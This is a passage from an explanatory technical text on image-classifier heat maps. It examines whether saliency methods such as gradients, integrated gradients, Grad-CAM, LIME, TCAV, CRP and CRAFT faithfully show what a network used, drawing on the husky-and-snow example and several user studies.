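The last step is to convert the scores to colours. Ayyar and colleagues describe the usual blue-to-red scale as covering scores between 0 and 1. Raw scores rarely fill that range, so software normally stretches them to fit. If it does this separately for each photograph, the highest-scoring region is always red, even if its score is tiny. In the two-patch example, the plain gradient is 0.7 per patch for Model A and 0.35 for Model B, but after stretching, the patches would be equally red for both models. LIME typically shows the top five superpixels, which has a similar effect because they are highlighted whether their coefficients are large or barely above zero.

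A display can also lose the sign of a pixel's score. The plain gradient map shows absolute values, so a pixel that would raise the class score if it became brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs when they applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. A map of absolute values would have shown each lesion as a solid spot, but theirs showed positive scores at the edges and negative scores inside, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

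### Maps for vision transformers

Most of these methods were developed when nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into a fixed grid of square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with information from the others. The original design adds a "class token" that doesn't correspond to any patch, and the network computes its answer from this token.

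LIME works on a transformer without modification because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Gradients and integrated gradients also work on transformers. Grad-CAM is harder to apply because a transformer has no convolutional feature maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Most of the papers did not fully explain how they did so.

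Wall and colleagues list six places within a single transformer block that could supply the numbers that stand in for feature maps, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights and the tokens at the end of the block. Each choice gives the heat map a different mathematical meaning, and some can make it useless. If the score is computed only from the class token, the patch tokens that leave the final block have no further effect on it, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map built on them is blank. Taking the tokens just before attention in the same block, as a popular software library does, avoids this. A cell's position in the map also becomes a less reliable guide to which part of the picture mattered. After many rounds of attention, a token also carries information from elsewhere in the picture, so a bright cell over the snow may partly reflect the animal beside it.

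Researchers have also developed methods specifically for transformers. Attention rollout follows the attention weights through the network:

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}$$

$A_L$ is the table of attention weights in layer $L$, which records how much each token draws on every other. The identity matrix $I$ represents what each token carries over unchanged. $R_L$ accumulates the result up to layer $L$, starting from $R_0 = I$. The class token's row in the final table becomes the heat map. The formula contains no label, so the maps for "wolf" and "husky" are the same, and the method is poorly suited to explaining why the network chose one over the other. AttnLRP, a newer method, starts from a label's score and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the inputs of each, with special rules for attention.

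*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 attribution methods on eight networks, one convolutional and seven transformers or hybrids. The 13 include LIME, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, so the old methods remain standard even on newer networks. Attention rollout and AttnLRP could be run on only one of the seven, because the other six lack the class-token attention table that both require. The best-scoring methods varied by network, and rankings from the convolutional network did not reliably hold for the transformers.

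## Whether the map marks what the classifier used

The argument from the husky picture depends on the heat map being faithful, meaning that it marks what the classifier used. A map can look sensible without being faithful. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, a map that marks the muzzle is wrong, even though most people would find it more convincing than one that marks the snow.

### Why faithfulness is hard to check

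Grading a heat map requires a correct map to compare it with. Nobody has one for an ordinary classifier, and an engineer who had one wouldn't need the heat map. Comparing several methods doesn't show which map is correct either, because the methods can disagree. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied three of them to a network trained to find security holes in program code. For the word "wcscpy", a command that copies text, one method gave a positive score, another a negative one and the third almost zero.

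Researchers often use a deletion test as a substitute for the correct map. They remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the model's output falls, on the theory that removing important features should lower it most. In one example from He and colleagues, the code network classified a passage as vulnerable with 100% confidence. Deleting the 20% of words that the plain gradient scored highest lowered this confidence to 27.67%, and deleting the top 20% from integrated gradients gave nearly the same result. Deleting 20% of the words at random lowered it further, to 11.87%, so by this test the random choice would be the best explanation of the three.

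The likely reason is that a network's output can collapse simply because the input is damaged. A passage missing a fifth of its words is unlike anything in the training data. So is a photograph full of grey holes, which image networks tend to label "jigsaw puzzle".

A better approach is to alter the training data so that the network comes to depend on a chosen feature, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with snow, and then check whether the map marks that feature. In one version of this test, He and colleagues continue training a finished network on inputs that carry a small added pattern, until the pattern alone makes the network output a particular label. They save copies of the network along the way. As the pattern gains influence over the output, a faithful map should cover more of the pattern. In one example with an image network, the correlation between influence and coverage was 0.979 for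 the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME. Integrated gradients and some other methods did well on these tests, although deletion tests had suggested that no method could cope with complex data.

The approach works only if the network learns the planted feature, which isn't guaranteed. In Van Busschbach's reconstruction of the husky experiment, the classifier did not simply rely on the snow, even though snow separated the two groups. Researchers therefore have to confirm that the network depends on the planted feature without using a heat map.

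### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Two years before their study of unknown spurious features, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, deliberately made a classifier depend on the background and confirmed that it did. They took about 5,000 photographs of birds and 5,000 of dogs from collections that include outlines of the animals, so they could replace the backgrounds. They put every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell birds from dogs.

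When tested on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, the network gave 97% of them the label of the animal that usually appeared on that background. Its accuracy was also 97% when the animals were present on their usual backgrounds, so the background was enough to determine the answer. These figures don't show that the animal had no influence, because neither set of pictures contained a bird in a bamboo forest or a dog in the sky.

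Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two ideal masks. The first gives full weight to the whole background and none to the animal. The second, more lenient mask is the first multiplied by the map that the same method produces for the background alone, so a method that marks only some parts of the bamboo can still match it. The researchers measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the patterns of light and dark in two pictures. Identical pictures score 1, and pictures with no common structure score about 0. The table shows averages over 190 pictures for nine of the methods.

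| Method | Similarity to first mask | Similarity to second mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP (a relative of LIME) | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Pattern Attribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
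| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.075 | 0.98 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second mask, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the planted background. They describe the evidence from the first mask as similar. That is true of 13 methods, which scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored close to zero on the first mask but had the two highest scores on the second.

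These two methods probably did detect the background. Both involve squaring, which exaggerates differences. A pixel with 30% of the highest score has only 9% of it after squaring, so the map becomes a few bright points on a nearly black picture. It therefore looks much less like a uniformly white background than like the second mask, which is also nearly black because it comes from the same method. The near-zero scores are thus due more to the mask than to the methods, but for the same reason a 0.98 on the second mask is weaker evidence than it seems.

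The comparison has a more general weakness. Adebayo and colleagues use the similarity between the maps and random noise, about 0.000003, as a reference point, and almost any map with some visible structure would beat that. Guided backpropagation scored about as well as the plain gradient, although a different kind of test has shown that its maps barely depend on a network's upper layers. Scoring a sound network's maps of the same pictures against the same masks would be more informative. If they scored nearly as high, the high scores would reflect the busy bamboo forest instead of the planted fault. A map that marks the background for every network would also produce false alarms, which Adebayo and colleagues measured in their 2022 study.

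A method that reveals a planted background may not reveal other faults, and in the 2020 study the maps did worse with two of them. When 10% of the training photographs had the wrong label, the maps for a mislabelled photograph closely resembled those from a network that had learned the correct label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. Maps of small pictures of clothing also looked alike whether the network had learned to classify clothing or something else, such as everyday objects.

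### Fifty-four testers and a faulty dog classifier

For the human half of the study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. They asked them to imagine working as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that distinguished ten breeds of dog. In the faulty version, the researchers had given each breed its own background in every training photograph:

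| Breed | Background | Breed | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | Canyon | Pug | Highway |
| Boxer | Empty room | Pomeranian | Running track |
| Chihuahua | Blue sky | Great Pyrenees | Snow |
| Newfoundland | Sand dunes | Yorkshire terrier | Bamboo |
| Saint Bernard | Waterfall | Wheaten terrier | Wheat field |

The testers saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the classifier's label and a heat map. They rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

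| Map | Sound classifier: median (mean) | Background-dependent classifier: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the testers tended not to recommend the faulty classifier, but their ratings varied widely and some did recommend it. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty classifier slightly higher on average than the sound one. For each of the three methods, most testers said the faulty classifier's map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but many of them still didn't reject the classifier.

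One reason is that the labels gave the testers no cause to doubt the classifier. The researchers tested the faulty classifier on photographs with the planted backgrounds, where a classifier that depends on the background should nearly always be right. Three other classifiers in the study produced wrong labels: one with a scrambled top layer, one trained on random labels, and one tested on breeds it had never learned. The testers firmly rejected all three, mostly because of the labels and rarely because of the maps. For the classifier trained on random labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1. In the husky experiment, two of the ten photographs showed revealing mistakes, so the students had a wrong answer that the map could help explain, while the dog testers had only a strange map next to a correct answer.

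A strange map can also misrepresent what the classifier used. The testers had no independent way to check the attribution method. They also found the integrated-gradients maps of the good classifier unconvincing, so they had little reason to treat an unconvincing map as evidence against another classifier.

The display may also have hidden the pattern, because four breeds on four different backgrounds look like ordinary variety. A tester would need several photographs of Great Pyrenees to notice that they always stand on snow. Even then, testers could reasonably disagree about whether the classifier is unfit for sale, since it would work well for a customer whose photographs had the same backgrounds.

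Adebayo and colleagues write in their abstract that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions". This seems a little too strong for the background fault. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the faulty classifier at least 1.5 points lower on average than the sound one, and wrong labels can hardly explain the difference. The maps may explain it, but so may the photographs, because a boxer pasted into an empty room looks suspicious even without a map. The researchers also caution that people may rely less on labels when they can't judge whether a label is right, as most people can with familiar dogs.

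*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), another user study, tested a different task and found that people who saw heat maps predicted a network's output somewhat more accurately than people who didn't. They were still right only 60.7% of the time, and the maps did not make them more confident.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Researchers can test an attribution method without knowing the right map. If a map reflects what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained Inception network with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. After each stage, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

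The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed practically the same even when the whole network was random. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The 2020 study repeated the test on another network, VGG-16, and found that several other methods that modify the backward calculation were also insensitive to the upper layers.

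A random network can produce a plausible map because such maps tend to trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that has a single filter, three pixels wide and three high. The filter moves across the image, the network sets negative results to zero, and the output $S$ is the sum of what remains. The gradient for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

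where $w_{km}$ are the nine weights of the filter, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. Inside an even patch, $a$ has the same value everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an outline $a$ changes from one position to the next, and the gradient changes with it. The outline therefore appears in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues also show that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no classifier at all, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heat maps.

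This kind of error would be especially misleading for the husky classifier. Because a husky has many more edges than smooth snow, a method that traces edges would mark the dog even if the classifier depended on the snow, and would falsely reassure an engineer.

With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map after several stages of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are. But when the researchers kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. Displaying absolute values hid much of this change.

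In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such networks do no better than chance on new pictures, because shuffled labels leave nothing general to learn. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. The integrated-gradients map of a handwritten zero also changed, mainly in the signs of its values, but still showed a recognisable zero. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

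Later papers have questioned how much these tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran them with eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to scrambling, although the result depends on how one draws the random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results also depend on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both mark that object because there is nothing else to mark. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed the test, as the plain gradient did: it marked the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random one.

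That is a fair defence of guided backpropagation against the charge that it only detects edges, but its maps can still stay the same while the upper layers of a large network change completely. Whether a method passes also depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps of the scrambled Inception network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

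Passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the network's weights. A method that converted the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would produce new noise. Researchers still use the test on newer kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps of its own transformer change greatly when the weights do, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model uses, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

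### The husky and the flute

A faithful map can still leave out most of what we want to know. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two nearly identical heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think the network had recognised the dog for good reasons. Rudin argues that showing maps only for the correct label gives people false confidence in both the map and the classifier.

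Both maps in the example could still be faithful. A network might use the same pixels to raise the score for "husky" and lower the score for "flute", and a map of absolute values would then be the same for both. Rudin argues that an explanation can be correct in what it includes but omit so much that it makes no sense. An engineer can check for this problem fairly easily by also computing the map for a plainly wrong label.

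The same problem occurs in current models that compare images with text. These models convert a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and score how well they match. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) took 4,276 photographs with hand-drawn outlines and computed heat maps for both present and absent objects. They then measured how well each map overlapped with the object present. With Grad-CAM on the model CLIP, the overlap was 44.68% for the right word and 33.83% for a wrong one. With another method on the model SigLIP, the figures were 37.66% and 36.65%, so the word made almost no difference to the overlap.

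They attribute this to the embeddings of the words. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the text embeddings of "dog" and "sheep", both of length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

$$a_B = \cos(\theta)\,a_A + a_{B\perp A}$$

where $a_{B\perp A}$ is the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". If the method is linear in the text embedding, as Bilgiç and colleagues assume, the map for "sheep" contains the map for "dog" multiplied by $\cos(\theta)$. They calculated this cosine for all 499,500 pairs of labels in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. It was never zero, and its average was 0.59.

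To fix this, they remove the part that a word shares with related words before computing the map. This raised the overlap for the right word from 44.68% to 51.43% with Grad-CAM on CLIP and hardly changed it for wrong words. In a study, 200 people also became better at naming the object a map was meant to show.

But a clearer map isn't necessarily more faithful. CLIP's matching score is linear in the text embedding, so the same equation applies to the score. A dog in the picture can therefore raise the score for "sheep", and a faithful map for "sheep" should then mark the dog. Bilgiç and colleagues call this a hallucination of the map, but it may partly reflect a real error in the model. Their corrected map explains a different score from the one the model uses.

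### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

Tests on particular networks don't show whether a method is reliable in general. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, is not reliable in general for a certain kind of question. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible orders of adding the features.

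The theorem concerns a photograph $x$ and one feature $j$, such as the brightness of a pixel. An engineer wants to know how the model's output behaves when this feature varies by up to $\delta$ in either direction and everything else stays the same. There are two candidate behaviours, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$. For instance, the output might stay flat under the first and rise under the second. The engineer may use any decision rule, as long as it uses only the attribution scores. The theorem has four conditions:

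1. The method is complete. Its scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$, the model's output for the photograph minus its average output over the baseline $\mu$, which can be one picture or many.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
3. The feature can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond $x_j \pm \delta$ on both sides, and the baseline has a positive probability of lying in this range but more than $\delta$ away from $x_j$.
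4. The class of possible models is rich enough. It contains every function that follows $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$ within $\delta$ of $x_j$, whatever the other features are, and is continuous and made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, every decision rule obeys

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability that the engineer correctly decides for $g^{(0)}$, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for $g^{(1)}$. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit, so by this worst-case measure, using the attribution scores is no better than guessing.

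A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the brightness of the snow, which is 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Model C's "wolf" score climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Model D's score stays at 0.2 until brightness reaches 0.7, then climbs steeply, passing 0.9 at a brightness of 0.8. By completeness, the attribution is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for both models. Yet slightly darker snow would sharply lower Model D's score and leave Model C's unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always build such pairs by adjusting how the model behaves far from the photograph until the attributions match.

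The theorem doesn't cover every method or every question. LIME is not complete in this sense, and for small enough changes the plain gradient is all the engineer needs. The theorem also doesn't rule out using a heat map to answer the husky picture's larger question of what would happen without the snow. Suppose the baseline for integrated gradients is the same photograph with grass in place of the snow. All pixels outside the snow then score zero, and the scores of the snow pixels add up to the change in output that the snow causes. But an engineer who has made that second photograph can get the same total by running the classifier on both and subtracting the outputs.

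A worst case over all possible models may also be too pessimistic about the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three collections of small images, with ten trained networks for each. They varied one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores could predict which pixels had an unusually large effect. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did little better than guessing. On tables of ordinary data, such as the chemical properties of wines, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The image result has limited bearing on the snow example because people read heat maps by region, and a method could be useless for single pixels but still identify a large patch that determines the answer.

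*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes little more than the existence of equally good models that rely on different features. Snow and wolves are correlated when most of the wolves in a collection stand on snow. Two networks with the same held-out accuracy could then differ in how much they depend on the snow, so a faithful map of one would not show how much the other depends on it.

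Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then answering it by running the model many times on altered inputs. Their example tests whether a 5% change in the pixels of a ten-pixel watermark moves the model's output by more than 1%. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of the models that depend on the watermark, without flagging any that don't.

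## What a highlighted patch of snow leaves unsaid

If a heat map is faithful and marks the snow, the engineer knows which part of the photograph the "wolf" score depends on, but not which property of that part. Snow is white, bright and evenly textured, lies along the bottom of the picture, and contrasts with a dark animal. The map would mark the same pixels whichever of these properties the classifier relied on. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the difference between where a model looks and what it sees there.

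In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a heat map for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered. They also found that such maps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whichever bird is in the picture. The location therefore explains little about why the network chose one species over another.

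### Seven rules that fit the same map

The rule that Ribeiro and colleagues reported accepted either snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. They can't have learned about the light background from a heat map of a snowy photograph. They presumably noticed it because some of their 60 additional photographs had a pale foreground but no snow.

A classifier could be following any of at least seven rules when its heat map highlights the snow below a husky. Testing it on three more photographs of a dark-coated husky would distinguish most of these rules. The photographs would show the dog on pale yellow sand, on old snow that has turned an even grey, and on dark grass under a white sky. The table shows what each rule predicts.

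| What the classifier responds to | Pale sand | Dirty snow | White sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow itself | husky | wolf | husky |
| White colour anywhere | husky | husky | wolf |
| Brightness anywhere | wolf | husky | wolf |
| A light area along the bottom | wolf | husky | husky |
| Even texture anywhere | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| A smooth area along the bottom | wolf | wolf | husky |
| Contrast between animal and background | wolf | husky | wolf |

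Only the brightness and contrast rules make the same three predictions, and a photo of a white dog on clean snow would distinguish between them. A real classifier could also combine several rules. The first rule is the least likely for the 2016 classifier, because a weighted sum of early-layer features can do little to distinguish snow from other pale, smooth surfaces.

An engineer who reads the map as "snow" might warn customers only about winter photographs, and the classifier would still fail on beaches. More maps of snowy pictures won't show which feature the classifier relies on, but the engineer can test this by swapping the background and watching the output.

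### Evidence that has no place in the picture

Some image properties don't belong to any one region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which LIME cannot explain by showing or hiding superpixels. Every superpixel is sepia, so the tone doesn't distinguish one from another. If the score depends on the average tone and LIME paints hidden patches grey, each patch gets a coefficient proportional to its area. The map would then highlight the five largest patches, and a viewer might conclude that the model recognises old cars or hats. Background blur can also affect the output, though it isn't an object anyone could point to. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes more generally that a concept can be encoded in the image as a whole.

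A classifier can also rely on something that is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A neuron $j$ encodes the absence of a concept in an image $x$ if adding the concept would lower its activation:

$$f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0])$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. A network can easily implement such a neuron with a negative weight from whatever detects the concept and some other source of positive input, so that the neuron is active when the concept is missing. For example, a network might give "Irish setter" a higher score partly because the picture contains no snout typical of other breeds, such as the Sussex spaniel.

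An ordinary heat map cannot mark that snout in a picture of a setter, because the picture doesn't contain one. The same problem arises when the husky classifier labels a picture "husky", which it does largely because there is no snow.

Hesse and colleagues propose computing a label's heat map on pictures of other things. A "husky" map of a wolf on snow should give the snow negative scores, which would show that snow counts against "husky". With only two labels, this is the "wolf" map with its signs reversed. The method is more useful with a thousand labels, where each may depend on the absence of different things. They tested it on a small hand-built network with an output that responds to rightward motion and is suppressed by leftward motion. The suppression appeared in the map computed on the other class but not in the ordinary map. They caution that a negative score can also be noise.

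### Why viewers feel that they know the reason

People who see the husky map rarely come away with seven hypotheses. They think they have seen the reason, and the following argument would explain why:

1. A heat map identifies a region but not which of its properties mattered.
2. A person who looks at the region recognises the most familiar thing in it, such as snow.
3. The person assumes that the classifier responded to that thing.
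4. The map would look the same if the classifier had responded to another property of the region.
5. The person's certainty about the property therefore comes from their own recognition and is not evidence about the classifier.

Premises 1 and 4 follow from what the maps measure, while premises 2 and 3 are claims about people. If those two claims are true, viewers should be about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

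Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written at the bottom. The caption always matched the picture for one network and was random for another. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each depended on the picture and how much on the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and stated their confidence. Using the maps, they answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were "very confident" in a similar share of their right and wrong answers.

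Achtibat and colleagues found the same mismatch. They trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around the image and another not to, then asked people whether the border had influenced the output. People shown heat maps from integrated gradients were right about half the time, yet reported the highest confidence of any group, about 77%.

These results support the claim that confidence is a poor guide, but they don't separately test whether people can infer which property of a region a network uses. The caption and the border are in different parts of the image, so viewers could have mistaken the location, and the maps may have been unclear. A better test would ask people to distinguish two networks that rely on different properties of the same region, such as brightness and texture.

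Heat maps can still help people predict a classifier's answers. Fel and colleagues used a benchmark in which people study a classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predict its answers on new pictures. In the part that uses the husky and wolf photographs, people correctly predicted about 62% of the answers without explanations and 82% with Grad-CAM maps, averaged over three sessions. The concept people supplied themselves was evidently good enough to predict the answers on most new pictures.

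This is less surprising than it seems, because the participants saw many photographs along with the classifier's answers and could discard guesses that didn't fit. Someone who sees only one map of one husky can't do that. The argument therefore applies best to the husky picture as people usually see it, on a single slide.

### Testing a concept by name

Concept-based explanations try to identify the property that mattered. Kim and colleagues introduced an early one, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a chosen concept, such as "striped", raises the score for a label, such as "zebra". It works as follows:

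1. The engineer collects pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.
2. The network processes both sets, and the engineer records the activations in one layer $l$.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$.
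4. For each picture $x$ of the label $k$, the engineer calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the label's score:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

5. The TCAV score is the share of these pictures for which $S$ is positive.
6. The engineer repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures and discards the concept if the scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

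In these formulas, $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations in layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ computes the label's score from them. The method doesn't need an image region, so an engineer could use it to test for sepia or blur.

In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely followed how much the networks depended on the picture and the word, whereas people could not reliably tell this from the heat maps. Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade had a fairly high score for grade 1, which was consistent with the network's tendency to mistake grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

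The method requires someone to think of the concept first, and an engineer who never suspects the background will not collect pictures of snow. The vector also captures whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be what the engineer had in mind. Photographs of snow are mostly white and bright, so a high score for "snow" would barely help to tell the seven rules apart. As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest training the linear classifier on two related concepts instead of one concept and random pictures. Training it on snow and white sand, for instance, would give a direction for what distinguishes the two.

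TCAV also counts the pictures that a concept pushes towards the label without measuring how far it pushes them, so a weak but consistent influence can get a perfect score.

### Finding concepts inside the network

Other methods start from the network's own features and leave the naming until last. Achtibat and colleagues developed concept relevance propagation (CRP) from an older attribution method that passes a label's score backwards through the network. At each neuron $j$, the older method divides the relevance $R_j$ among the inputs $i$ in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$, which add up to $z_j$:

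$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

CRP does the same but passes relevance through only one chosen channel of a layer, where a channel is the output of one filter. This produces a separate heat map for each channel. The software then searches a collection for the pictures in which a given channel contributed most to a label's score and crops them to the relevant part. A person looks at the crops and decides what they have in common.

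The researchers applied CRP to a photograph of a safe, for which the ordinary map marked a horizontal band containing a watermark. The crops for the most relevant filters showed white strokes in written characters. The network still recognised the safe when the researchers switched off 20 of these filters one after another, so the watermark contributed to the answer but did not determine it. One of the filters also responded to watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, but the network used it for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web as well. The name "watermark" would therefore have been wrong, and an engineer who deleted the filter because of it might have made the network worse at recognising pumas.

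In the border experiment, people shown CRP explanations correctly recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and its lack of influence 72.6%. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. But participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. In the woodpecker example, the researchers admit that labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on their "subjective understanding" of the crops.

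CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, looks for patterns across many channels, since a network may spread one concept over several of them:

1. The engineer gathers pictures to which the network gives a certain label, including those it gets wrong.
2. The software cuts them into random crops and records the activations of each crop in one layer, as a table $A$ with no negative numbers.
3. It approximates the table by a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers, $A \approx UW^\top$. Each column of $W$ is a candidate concept, and $U$ lists how strongly each crop contains it.
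4. It weakens the concepts at random and measures how much the output varies. The importance of concept $i$ is the share of this variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were fixed:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\bigl(\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\bigr)}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

5. An ordinary attribution method then shows where each concept occurs in a given photograph.

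$Y$ is the network's output, $M_i$ is the random weakening of concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ is the random weakening of all the other concepts. If the crops for a concept look like a jumble, the engineer can take the 10% that show it most strongly and repeat the procedure in an earlier layer.

Fel and colleagues examined a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heat map shows which parts of the picture mattered but doesn't explain the mistake. Their method, CRAFT, found two main concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people who clear snow from a driveway often wear ski pants. The network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training.

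This is a much better explanation than a bright patch, but it still depends on the names given to the concepts. A reader might equally label the crops "thick pale fabric" or "creases", and either would fit the astronaut. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label and that this may lead to confirmation bias.

In the benchmark with the husky and wolf photographs, the added information seems to help. People who saw CRAFT's concepts without their locations predicted 85% of the classifier's answers, slightly more than with Grad-CAM, and people who saw both concepts and locations predicted 94%. But for a network that distinguishes red foxes from kit foxes, people with CRAFT predicted about 52% of the answers, compared with 60% for people without any explanation. None of the other methods helped there either.

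### Sparse autoencoders and names chosen by machine

More recent work often uses sparse autoencoders, which researchers first applied widely to language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations $x$ of the first as a sum of many possible features, most of them switched off at any one time:

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b$$

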